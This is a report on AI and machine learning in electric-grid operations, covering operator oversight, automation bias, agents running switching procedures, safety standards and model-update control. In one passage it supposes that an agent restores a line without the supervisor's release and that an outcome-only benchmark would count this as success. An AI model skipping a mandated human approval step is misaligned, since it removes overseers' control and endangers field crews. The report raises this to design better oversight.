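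Finally, the procedure leaves a record that an auditor can compare with the written steps. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. An article in Utility Dive gives the example of a program that monitors a utility's computer network and reduces 10,000 events a day to 500 alerts. Auditors may ask why the program dismissed the other 9,500, and according to the article, most utilities could not tell them.

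A utility that keeps the inputs, the model version and the operator's response can rerun a frozen model and get the same score. Showing that an operator's decision to dismiss a warning was justified is harder, because the score doesn't come with a reason that an auditor could compare with a rule.

### Machine learning in control rooms

NERC said in a November 2024 white paper that the operator should have the final input on actions generated by AI. In accounts of their own work, grid operators mostly describe tools less directly connected to the equipment, such as forecasts that people use for planning.

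The widest survey is in CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a technical brochure on control rooms. Between late 2022 and early 2023, its working group asked 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, where they used or were considering machine learning. The group then chose five applications based on their maturity and the industry's interest: forecasting renewable generation, assessing whether the grid can withstand disturbances, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. An error in relieving congestion could lead directly to a bad switching or dispatch decision, while a forecasting error usually leaves time for correction.

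ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) gives a narrower picture from one organisation, which manages 90 percent of the electric load in Texas. It lists two current uses: forecasting how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and detecting anomalies in market prices. ERCOT also sees potential in tools that would recommend actions to operators in real time. It is more cautious about language models because their probabilistic nature and limited working context make them less reliable in critical applications, but it describes them as promising supportive tools under expert oversight. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, similarly concluded from its own trials that AI's potential would take time to realise.

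Adoption in 2026 is hard to measure because utilities have not had to disclose it. Connecticut's attorney general said in October that the state's utilities were using AI but that the extent was not public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). He and the state's consumer counsel have asked for an inquiry that would list each system and its level of human oversight. In September, New York's regulator ordered utilities to report their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The first reports are due in mid-November and may show how many tools are used in control rooms. The uses WXXI News mentions are inspections, outage modelling and customer service.

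Surveys of intentions are a poor substitute for data on actual use. POWER magazine's *Empowering the Grid* cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives, of whom 96 percent called AI a strategic focus and 42 percent said they were still at an exploratory or early stage. The sample included oil and gas companies, and the question did not distinguish customer chatbots from tools for dispatchers.

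Much of the work on tools for operators is still research. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services plan to test their tool in the laboratory's operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. POWER magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that several of the 278 research projects the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 concern grid operations. The clearest claim of use comes from a software supplier, OATI, whose *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes three deployments as moving from pilot to production. According to Wilden's October report, forecasting and maintenance are still the main applications, and uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use.

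### The time available for a human check

Dispatch and switching decisions, unlike a relay's trip, leave time for human approval, but computing a recommendation and carrying it out use some of that time. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 15 minutes. If the model needs one minute to produce a recommendation and the switching takes five, the operator has nine minutes to check it. If three lines are overloaded at once, the operator has three minutes for each. In the blackout of August 2003, many of the key lines tripped within five minutes of one another, so an approval step would have been useless by then.

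A control room can protect the time operators need to check a model's recommendation by deciding beforehand what happens if that time runs out. For example, if nobody has approved the recommendation after nine minutes, a conventional action could take effect, such as reducing the output of a particular power station. Without such a default, an operator who runs out of time must either accept the recommendation unread or do nothing.

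### Automation bias

People also tend to over-rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, explains that this bias is usually measured by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This separates automation bias from errors the person would have made anyway.

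*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a version of this method to compare people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made their own identification, then saw an AI recommendation and could change their answer. The experiment counted a change to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and a change to a right one as correct use. The rate of automation bias was 9.0 percent in one group (143 cases) and 3.9 percent in the other (20 cases). The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It did not measure errors of omission, which can occur in a control room when a person fails to notice a problem because the system raised no alarm.

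Screen design can make the bias worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. A control-room screen that lets the operator accept a suggestion with one click but requires a typed justification to refuse it would create the same imbalance in effort.

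Trained operators may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine also tested experts on real tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of bias. The survey suggests that much of the effect comes from people who have no incentive to review the advice properly. Grid operators have that incentive, but most of the studies that found bias also involved predictions, which are harder to check, and a recommendation about how the grid will behave after a switching operation is a prediction.

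According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, earlier evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases bias, and the effect may depend on the task. None of these experiments took place in a grid control room.

### What approval is worth

A calculation with assumed rates shows that the level of bias is not what matters most. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions an operator working alone would make 50 errors, a model would make 30, and both would be wrong in five cases. Suppose also that the operator drops a correct judgement to follow wrong advice 9 percent of the time, and accepts correct advice in 60 percent of the cases where the operator would otherwise be wrong.

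| Before the operator sees the advice | Decisions | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 925 | 0 |
| Operator right, model wrong | 25 | 2.25 |
| Operator wrong, model right | 45 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 25.25 |

Together, the operator and the model make about 25 errors, half as many as the operator alone but only about five fewer than the model's 30. The operator stops almost 23 of the model's errors but adds 18 by refusing correct advice.

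If the operator gave up a correct judgement half the time and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 35.5 errors, more than the model makes unaided. Approval therefore helps only if the operator can tell good advice from bad. Training an operator to be generally more suspicious would stop more of the model's errors but also increase the 18.

To do this, the operator needs something to check the advice against. ERCOT discusses several ways to explain a model's output. SHAP gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one near a particular case, and counterfactual explanations show what change in the inputs would have changed the output. These methods can expose a model that relies on something irrelevant. But a model can weight the right inputs correctly and still be wrong, so an operator who finds the explanation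 plausible still needs to check the recommendation.

Checking the consequences is more direct. If a model recommends opening a breaker to relieve an overloaded line, the operator can simulate the grid with that breaker open and see whether any other line would be overloaded and whether the grid would still meet the N-1 rule. The operator doesn't need to understand the model's weights to do this. Much of the protection therefore comes from the simulation, which a computer could run before showing the recommendation to anyone.

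### Loss of skill

Operators who rarely make a type of decision may lose the ability to judge it. Suppose operators at one desk relieve 200 overloads a year, and a model starts handling 95 percent of them. The operators are left with ten, probably the most unusual, so they face harder cases with less practice.

The evidence that control-room operators lose skills by relying on a machine learning tool is weak. CIGRE raises the concern by analogy with financial markets, where the World Economic Forum has warned about over-reliance on technology and a diminishing role for human judgement. The analogy does not show that operators' skills have declined, but it is a reason to measure their performance without the tool, for example by turning it off in training exercises.

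A control room can also require operators to record their own judgement before they see the model's, as in the West Point experiment. This keeps them in practice and lets the utility measure how often they abandon a correct judgement after seeing the model's. It takes as long as working without the model, so a utility might require it for only a random tenth of decisions.

### Escalating uncertain cases

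A utility can let the model handle the cases where it is confident and escalate the rest, instead of asking a person to approve everything. The simplest abstention rule uses two thresholds. A program that sorts alarms might forward those that score above 0.9, dismiss those below 0.1 and send everything between to an operator. The utility can also escalate a case when a conformal prediction set contains both answers.

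The number of cases that people can review limits escalation. Suppose a model handles 400 cases a day and gets 16 wrong. The utility escalates the 40 least certain cases, which include 12 of the 16 errors. At six minutes each, they take an operator four hours. If the operator corrects 90 percent of the errors and changes no correct answers, 1.2 of those errors remain, along with the four in the other 360 cases, so the total falls from 16 errors a day to 5.2.

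Now suppose the utility becomes more cautious and escalates 100 cases, including 14 of the errors. At six minutes each, these would take ten hours. If the operator still has only four hours, each case gets 2.4 minutes, and the operator might correct only 60 percent of the errors. Then 5.6 errors remain among the escalated cases and two among the others, for a total of 7.6, which is more than when the utility escalated fewer cases.

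The 500 daily security alerts in Utility Dive's illustration would quickly reach this limit. At five minutes each, they would take about 42 hours to review, more than five people could do in eight-hour shifts. If just one in 1,000 of the 9,500 dismissed events was a genuine threat, the program would miss nine or ten threats a day.

Daily averages also understate the workload in the busiest hours. A storm might produce 400 cases in two hours, many of them unlike the training data. If the model escalated a quarter of them, the operator would receive one every 72 seconds. A utility should set its thresholds from the number of cases its staff can review in the busiest hour, much as it would set a false-trip budget for a detector. PNNL's researchers similarly want AI to sort information for operators without overwhelming them.

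In the example, four errors never reached the operator because the model had high confidence in them. Lowering the threshold catches some of these errors but takes a lot of time. Fixed triggers that don't use the model's score can catch others. The utility might escalate any case in which a measurement is missing, the grid's layout is outside the operating envelope, or a simulation doesn't match the model's prediction.

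Whoever receives the case needs the authority to act on it, as the shift manager has in the line-restoration procedure. An alert sent only to the protection engineer might reach the person who best understands the fault but is not authorized to order switching. The message should give the readings, the reason for escalation, the time left and what will happen if nobody responds. The readings should come first, because putting the model's recommendation at the top may bias the recipient.

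### Language models that carry out procedures

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it look up data and take actions. Such an agent could in principle read a procedure and carry it out, but small error rates accumulate over many steps. If the agent performs each step correctly with probability r and its errors are independent, it completes n steps correctly with probability rⁿ. At 99 percent per step, it completes a 20-step procedure without error about 82 percent of the time.

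| Reliability per step | All 20 steps correct |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |
| 99.95% | 99% |

In practice, errors are not independent. An agent that misreads the line's name at the first step may get every later step wrong, while an agent that notices a mistake can go back and correct it. Some errors are harmless, while others, such as skipping the hold point, can kill someone. The table is therefore a guide to how reliability falls as a procedure gets longer, not a prediction for any particular agent.

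*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,811 tasks in ten industrial domains, including aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. A language model wrote the procedures, data and tools, and human experts checked them. The researchers then made the procedures more realistic by adding background detail, outdated alternatives and, in some cases, unneeded tools that resembled the right ones.

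Nandi and colleagues compared a function-calling agent, which selects from a list of program functions, with a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with actions. The function-calling agent completed 27 percent of tasks on average and the ReAct agent 48 percent. If each task had ten independent steps, these rates would correspond to about 88 and 93 percent per step. When the list of tools was much longer than the task required, the agents chose a wrong tool nearly every time. The researchers contrast this with success rates above 90 percent on ToolBench, an earlier tool-use benchmark.

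These figures date from mid-2025 and probably understate what current models can do. The difference between the two designs is more likely to stay relevant, because it shows that the software around a model can matter a great deal. The procedure itself can matter as much. Nandi and colleagues describe a real hospital registration procedure that tells staff to verify a patient's insurance at two separate steps without saying how, or why they should do it twice. Experienced staff know what is meant. A utility that gives its own procedures to an agent may find that they depend on similar unwritten knowledge.

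To assess safety, a benchmark should check how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does. An agent could restore the line without waiting for the supervisor's release, and a test that checked only the final state of the breakers would count this as a success. *SOPBench* (2025), a separate project with a similar name, criticises earlier benchmarks for overlooking whether agents follow the required routine. Its 663 tasks in five domains test this, along with whether agents respect the constraints on each action. Neither benchmark covers power-grid switching.

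### Fixed code around the model

A utility can avoid relying on the agent's memory of the sequence by putting the sequence in ordinary code. For the line restoration, the program would work as follows:

1. The program checks the entry conditions against the control system's data and stops if any of them fails.
2. The language model reads the relay's record and fills in a short form with the type of fault and its estimated distance.
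3. The program rejects the form if a value is missing or impossible, such as a fault at 60 ohms on a 40-ohm line.
4. The program asks the field supervisor for a release and cannot continue without it.
5. The operator reviews the form and gives the command to energise the line from station A.
6. The program checks the voltage before it allows the breaker at B to close.

In this design, the model cannot skip the hold point because it has no access to the breaker commands. It can make errors only in the form.

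If code handles 16 of 20 steps without error and the model handles the other four with 99 percent reliability each, all 20 succeed in 96 percent of runs, compared with 82 percent if the model handles every step. If the program's checks also detect 90 percent of the model's errors and stop the procedure, about 0.4 percent of runs contain an undetected error and about 3.5 percent end with a call to the operator. The calculation assumes that the code is correct, but engineers can review and test 16 explicit steps by conventional means.

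In Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind, by contrast, language models coordinate several agents. One agent schedules power generation, and another uses weather forecasts to simulate where a hurricane could damage equipment. The language models influence the order of the work, but all numerical results come from tested tools, which reduces the risk of invented numbers. Letting the models influence the order is reasonable for a planning study, where running an analysis in the wrong order wastes time, but fixed code should control the sequence of switching steps because that sequence protects the crew.

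The drawback is that somebody has to write the program. Nandi and colleagues describe conventional process automation as effective but brittle and labour-intensive, because people have to translate each procedure into formal rules. A utility could start with the procedures it uses most often or those where skipping a step would be most dangerous.

### A simulated grid with many AI users

So far each model has advised one control room. In *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as more operators on the same grid use AI.

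Their simulation is a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for consumers. Each chooses an amount of power. Generators want low costs and buyers want high benefits, and everyone pays a large penalty if total generation doesn't match total demand. At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it choose again. The probability of choosing an action a is:

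*P(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / sum of exp(T × u) over all available actions*

Here u is the operator's payoff and T controls how strongly it favours the best action. Bad actions are unlikely but never impossible.

Operators with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others could only choose actions close to their current one. The researchers varied the number of AI users from one to 12 on each side of the market and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps. With few AI users, total welfare rose slowly towards its maximum. With more AI users, welfare rose faster but became less stable, and more runs fell to a much worse outcome and stayed there.

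The wider choice of actions was the cause. Suppose an operator has a 0.1 percent chance of picking each clearly bad action. An operator with four bad options nearby picks one 0.4 percent of the time, and the change is small enough for the next operator to correct. With 99 bad options, an operator picks one 9.9 percent of the time, and some of those changes are very large. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI users to nearby actions too, the runs converged steadily, but to a welfare level about 60 times further below zero than in the best cases.

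Giving operators faster decisions, more reliable communications or a stronger preference for the best action did not cause the same decline. The result is therefore more about freedom of action than about AI. The study used no trained model, and the same fall to a poor outcome occurred in the researchers' version of the original game, where every operator had the full range of choices. The researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study on which they based the game. Their text and the description of their graphs also differ on whether the fast and stable case had three or six AI users on each side.

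In a later article for general readers, RAND attributes the decline partly to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the AI users' unexpected moves. But the simulation doesn't model operators' understanding, and in the working paper the operators without AI mainly helped, because their small moves limited the damage. RAND also concludes that AI on the grid needs active and capable human oversight, but the simulation didn't test oversight. The simulation does give some support to limiting how far an AI system may change a setting in one step, and such limits also make written procedures predictable to others.

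### Events that the procedure did not foresee

The argument against strict procedures is that people write them for events that have already happened or are easy to imagine. A person following a rigid procedure during the Iberian blackout might have done no better than the automatic load shedding that failed to stop it. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from a US national laboratory, places compliance with NERC's rules alongside flexibility when disturbances occur, reluctance to oversimplify and deference to experts.

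In unforeseen events, a model's speed is useful mainly for finding options, which an operator should then check with a conventional simulation if there is time. Supporters of AI can argue that a model would help most in these events because it can examine possibilities that nobody wrote down. In a speech reported by POWER magazine, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that the uncertainties facing the grid can produce billions of plausible scenarios and that operators evaluate only a handful. His group trains models on grid data to predict the results much faster than conventional simulation. But unforeseen events are the least likely to resemble the training data, and RAND warns that AI could therefore make erratic decisions in an emergency.

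A procedure can allow for events its steps don't cover by stating when to abandon those steps. If the voltage is far too high after the operator energises the line from A, the operator can open the breaker again and call the shift manager, because the line can stay dead while they decide what to do. When voltage is rising across a whole region, someone has to act immediately, so the procedure has to name a person who may depart from the usual sequence. That person can take a model's suggestion, tell the neighbouring control rooms what is about to happen, and record the reason. The others on the grid then still know who is in charge and what to expect, even though the procedure didn't specify the action.

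## Standards, certification and the control of model changes

Equipment standards set out who must accept a protection function before anyone relies on it, much as written procedures set out who may act. An assessor cannot see how the function behaves in every situation, so much of the evidence concerns how engineers specified, built and tested it. Machine learning changes how they do this work, and standards bodies are still adapting.

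### Approving a conventional function

Under IEC 61508, developers turn a requirement into code in stages, then test the result against each stage in reverse order. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the example of software that must trip a reactor on high pressure. The architecture assigns the pressure measurement to an input module, the logic to a safety controller and the valve command to an output module. The detailed design names the transmitter, the valve and the channel for each. Programmers write the code and test each software module against its design. They then test the assembled software against the architecture, and finally the finished function against the requirement.

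Links between these documents let a reviewer trace a requirement to its code and tests. They also let the reviewer trace code back to its requirement and find any code that has none, which may do something nobody asked for.

The standard's recommendations on development techniques also vary by SIL. In Lundteigen's table, for example, static analysis, which checks code without running it, has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique must explain why. Independent assessors then check the plans, specifications and test records. In process plants, one such assessment is mandatory before start-up, and others follow at regular intervals during operation.

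Manufacturers of protection relays rely more on type tests under IEC 60255. They test a few samples of a design, and the results apply to every unit built to it. Some tests expose the relay to heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference. For distance relays, Part 121 also covers how accurately the relay measures its reach and how fast it trips, with faults at different positions and sources of different strengths. The utility then tests its own settings before putting the relay into service.

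### Which steps a learned component breaks

Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A developer can therefore follow every recommended technique and still not know what the trained network will do.

| Step | Relay with a 32-ohm rule | Trained fault detector |
|---|---|---|
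| Requirement | Trip below 32 ohms | The task is clear, but nobody can state the right score for every window |
| Design | Each requirement belongs to a module | Examples replace most of the detailed design |
| Code review | A reviewer reads the logic | A reviewer can read the program that runs the network, but learns little from the weights |
| Module test | Tests exercise each branch of the logic | No branch corresponds to a requirement, so coverage is hard to define |
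| Type test | Engineers can infer results between test points | A pass at two points guarantees nothing between them |
| Modification | Engineers retest the changed module and whatever depends on it | Retraining may change the response to any input |

*Railway Applications*, iTeh Standards' catalogue page for a draft amendment to the European railway software standard EN 50716, describes the programs that train and run a neural network as ordinary software that developers can build to the required SIL. But the draft warns that the training data probably don't represent every possible input, and that a tester can't tell how much of the trained behaviour the tests have covered.

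Type tests also assume that every unit of a design behaves the same way. A manufacturer can meet this condition by selling every utility the same neural network with frozen weights. If a utility trains a separate neural network for each line, each network is in effect a new type.

Engineers once raised similar objections to software itself. Lundteigen recalls that when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists preferred hardwired relay logic because software was less transparent, could hide faults for years and was too easy to modify. Industry responded by developing methods for safety software, and the first edition of IEC 61508 followed in 1998. This history is a good reason not to treat today's standards as permanent. The comparison is only partly reassuring, though, because reviewers could always read a controller's program and lacked only an agreed way to develop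 and check it. For a neural network, they have neither a program they can read nor an agreed way to develop and check it.

### Artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, mentions artificial intelligence in a table of techniques for software architecture. The chipmaker Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the entry:

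| Level | Position on artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | No recommendation for or against |
| SIL 2 | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | Not recommended |
| SIL 4 | Not recommended |

Lundteigen writes that this edition does not permit AI, but the table is less strict, because a developer may use a technique that is "not recommended" by justifying the choice. The entry is also narrower than many summaries suggest. Its full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so, read literally, it doesn't cover a network that detects short circuits. Developers still have little room, because the rest of the standard applies to such a network, including the requirements for a correct specification and predictable behaviour, which Lundteigen says are hard to achieve with AI. For the same reason, AI isn't simply permitted at SIL 1, where the table gives no recommendation for or against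 it.

Voting on the final draft of Part 3 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The list of changes to Part 3 includes new requirements on regression testing but doesn't mention the old entry on AI. For Part 1, the IEC lists a clarification of how the scope treats AI.

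An earlier draft of Part 1 shows what that clarification might mean. According to *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, a page from the British standards body BSI, the draft sorts software into three technology classes. IEC 61508 applies to class I on its own and to class II together with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft provides no way to apply the standard to class III software, though a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs it. If the final text keeps this scheme, the treatment of a function will depend on its technology class rather than on whether it uses AI.

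The railway amendment is more cautious. It adds guidance without changing any technical requirement, and it describes verifying trained software as a problem nobody can yet be confident of solving. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways don't currently use AI where the higher SILs apply. It contrasts typical model accuracies of 80 to 99 percent with the hazard rates that a SIL permits. These figures aren't directly comparable, because accuracy is measured per decision and hazard rates per hour, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

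### The three cases in TR 5469

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that engineers use to develop a safety function. As a technical report, it contains information rather than requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a product against it.

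The Bureau of Indian Standards has also published the full text as an identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The text classifies each application by where the AI is and what it can affect. The table adds possible examples from power systems.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make the function's decisions automatically | A network that orders a breaker to open |
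| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make those decisions | A model that looks for defects in the relay's own hardware |
| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function may involve automated decisions by AI | A tool that generates trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without such decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often lines become overloaded |
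| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A maintenance model on a separate computer |

The technology class depends on how far engineers can show that the AI has the properties a safety function needs. Existing standards are enough for class I. They cover only part of the task for class II, but additional methods can fill the gap. No known methods can fill it for class III. One product can contain components of different classes. The libraries that multiply a network's weights may belong to class I, while the trained network probably belongs to class II or III.

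At levels A1 to C, class II needs an appropriate set of additional requirements, and TR 5469 offers no solution for class III. At level D, existing methods of risk reduction suffice for every class. The AI may keep learning in service only at level D.

This scheme is more useful than a blanket rule because it separates a network that trips a breaker from one that suggests test cases. A network belongs to class II if additional methods can give enough assurance, but the scheme doesn't settle whether they can, which is what supporters and opponents of learned protection disagree about. A developer might combine proofs, tests and monitoring to make a reasonable case that a small detector with four physical inputs belongs to class II, but it would be much harder to make that case for a language model.

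It can also be unclear whether a model belongs in level D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts where leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the danger. The designers assign the model to level D because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. This separation protects the shutdown system from the model's errors. However, an operator who trusts a wrong prediction might miss the chance to stop a leak early, and the shutdown system would then have to act. One example of level C in TR 5469 is a change in how often a safety system has to act, so an assessor could reasonably question the level D classification.

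### The unfinished specification

TS 22440 is meant to turn this report into something developers can follow. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Part 1 is to contain the requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The vote on the committee draft of Part 3, an early version for national bodies to comment on, closed on 11 April 2026 according to the record of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, or on 10 April according to the IEC's record. The hydrogen paper, from October, still lists the specification as a committee draft under development.

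If IEC 61508 appears in early 2027 with the scope in the 2025 draft, it will refer developers of class II software to a specification that may not exist yet. Until that specification exists, developers will have to agree with their assessor, case by case, on the additional evidence.

### Aviation and nuclear power

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute for the broken steps, called learning assurance. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the developer first defines the conditions in which the model will operate. The developer then has to show that the data are correct and cover those conditions, that the training process is under control, and that the model performs well enough on data it hasn't seen. Converting a model to run on an aircraft computer can change its behaviour, so the developer verifies it after training and again after conversion.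 The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard on the same subject, ARP6983/ED-324.

EASA's paper covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, but not more autonomous systems or models that keep learning in service. A learned relay that trips a line within milliseconds, with no person involved, would probably be too autonomous for this guidance, even though aviation has the most developed account of the evidence needed for certification.

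Nuclear regulators start from the design process and the consequences of failure. *Machine learning in safety critical industry domains* (Linnosmaa, Tikka and colleagues, 2020) cites a common position by experts from several nuclear regulators and safety authorities that assessors can't judge software only by testing the finished code, and must also consider how developers specified, designed and wrote it. A high test score would therefore not be enough to justify using machine learning to trip a reactor. In a 2024 joint paper on AI, the Canadian, British and US regulators base the level of care needed on the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure.

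These positions still allow some uses of AI. Linnosmaa and colleagues found that Finnish nuclear organisations were most interested in processing documents and requirements, predicting maintenance needs and supporting control-room operators. Such uses can keep the AI out of the safety function, so they avoid the demand that nobody can yet meet. In practice, aviation and nuclear power limit AI to a similar extent, but in different ways. EASA asks for detailed evidence about the model and restricts its autonomy, while nuclear regulators expect an understandable design and accept a less understandable one only where a failure would do little harm.

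### Safety cases

A developer who can't follow the prescribed steps can instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that such arguments will have to fill the gap between AI and conventional good practice.

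Consider the learned function that may trip the 40-ohm line at once when the relay measures between 32 and 40 ohms, but cannot block the ordinary trip after 0.3 seconds. The main claim is that adding the model makes the line's protection no less safe. Three further claims support it:

1. **Missed faults do no additional harm.** A review of the fixed logic shows that no output of the model can delay or prevent the ordinary trip.
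2. **False trips are rare enough.** The utility sets a limit of one per relay in ten years, and 30 relay-years in monitoring mode without a false trip support it at 95 percent confidence.
3. **The evidence describes the installed version.** The relay checks the identity of the model file and ignores the model if it doesn't match.

Because the claim about missed faults needs no statistics, an assessor can concentrate on the claim about false trips. That claim depends on whether the monitoring period included enough faults just beyond station B, which the model is most likely to misclassify. If only two occurred, 30 relay-years of monitoring is much weaker evidence than it appears.

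*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a similar argument for cars. A verifiable monitor detects when an AI component has failed without warning and puts the vehicle into a safe state, so the case for safety rests mainly on the monitor. The paper presents this as a clear path to certifying AI for the most critical uses, which is too optimistic as a general claim because a trip decision has no safe state for a monitor to switch to.

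Critics object that safety cases encourage their writers to look for evidence that a system is safe instead of ways it is unsafe. The best-known example is the loss of the British reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 in 2006, which killed 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because those involved assumed the Nimrod was already safe. The safety case gave false confidence that someone had looked for these hazards, though a checklist might not have revealed them either.

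Safety cases are also harder to compare and to reject. Two assessors can usually agree on whether a developer performed a required test, but they may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. An assessor with little experience of machine learning may not notice a weak argument. UL 4600, a US standard that requires safety cases for autonomous vehicles, warns that conformance doesn't guarantee a safe vehicle.

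These objections are better reasons to combine the two approaches than to abandon safety cases. A utility can keep the prescribed steps for the program, the hardware and the fixed logic, and use a safety argument only for the learned part. It can also pay an independent team to challenge that argument by looking for conditions in which the model fails.

### Updating a model

Approval applies to a particular version. Suppose a manufacturer sells version 1.0 of a fault detector with frozen weights. A wind farm then connects nearby, and the manufacturer retrains the detector with new examples to produce version 1.1.

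The utility first needs to know exactly what has changed. The record should include the weights, threshold, training data and training program, as well as the processor and numerical libraries that run the model. The IET similarly recommends extending configuration control to data, algorithms, tools and third-party code. The program's version number isn't enough, because the same program can load different weights. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, shows whether even one weight differs.

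An impact analysis then lists the claims that the change might affect. After retraining, every claim that depends on the model's output must be verified again. The claim about missed faults in the safety case above remains valid, because it holds for any output.

Next come regression tests, which check that the new version still does what the old one did correctly. Suppose that version 1.0 detects 2,990 of 3,000 recorded faults and version 1.1 detects 2,995. The total suggests a clear improvement, but a comparison fault by fault might give this result:

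| | 1.1 detects the fault | 1.1 misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0 detects the fault** | 2,986 | 4 |
| **1.0 misses the fault** | 9 | 1 |

Version 1.1 fixes nine misses and introduces four. If the versions were equally good and the faults independent, each of these 13 differences would be equally likely to favour either version. The probability of at least nine favouring version 1.1 would then be 13 percent, so the improvement may be luck. Individual misses also matter. If all four new ones are close to a power station, the utility might sensibly keep version 1.0 despite its lower score.

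Retraining a model restarts any failure-free count and invalidates earlier proofs. The retrained model, version 1.1, therefore needs new test data, repeated proofs and a period in monitoring mode alongside version 1.0. The utility should keep version 1.0 ready to reinstall.

Someone has to approve the model again after an update, which takes less work if a fixed-rule safeguard limits what the model can do. TR 5469 suggests planning for changes during development, with a protocol that defines what will trigger an update and which actions must follow. An assessor could approve this protocol in advance to make routine updates faster, but that approval must not extend to whatever the retrained model turns out to do.

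### Would NERC's rules register the change?

In North America, CIP-010, one of NERC's cybersecurity standards, requires utilities to control changes to important computer systems on the grid. Under version 4, the utility records a baseline for each relevant system: its operating system or firmware, commercial and open-source software, custom software, accessible network ports and security patches. The utility must authorise and document any change from this baseline.

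Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, published by a consultancy in September 2026, argues that a vendor can change a model's behaviour without touching the baseline. Whether this happens depends on how the vendor delivers the update:

- **The new weights arrive in a new firmware version.** The baseline changes, so the utility has to authorise the update.
- **An unchanged program loads a new weights file.** The utility will notice only if it treats the file as software, which the list doesn't clearly require.
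- **The model runs on the vendor's server.** Nothing on the utility's own equipment need change, so the baseline may stay the same while the recommendations on an operator's screen become different.

This is the consultancy's interpretation, not a ruling by NERC, but it follows from what the baseline contains. Many advisory tools may also fall outside the standard. Even when a change alters the baseline, CIP-010 mainly requires the utility to check that its cybersecurity controls still work. That check would not show that a detector now misses more faults.

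A utility can close the gap itself by adding the hash of the weights and the threshold to its baseline. If the model runs on a vendor's server and the utility can't inspect the weights, it can replay the same 100 recorded cases every night and compare the scores. A difference larger than rounding error shows that something has changed. Matching scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since an update might affect only other cases. The contract should therefore also require the vendor to give notice of every update and allow the utility to refuse it.

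### The law in Europe and the United States

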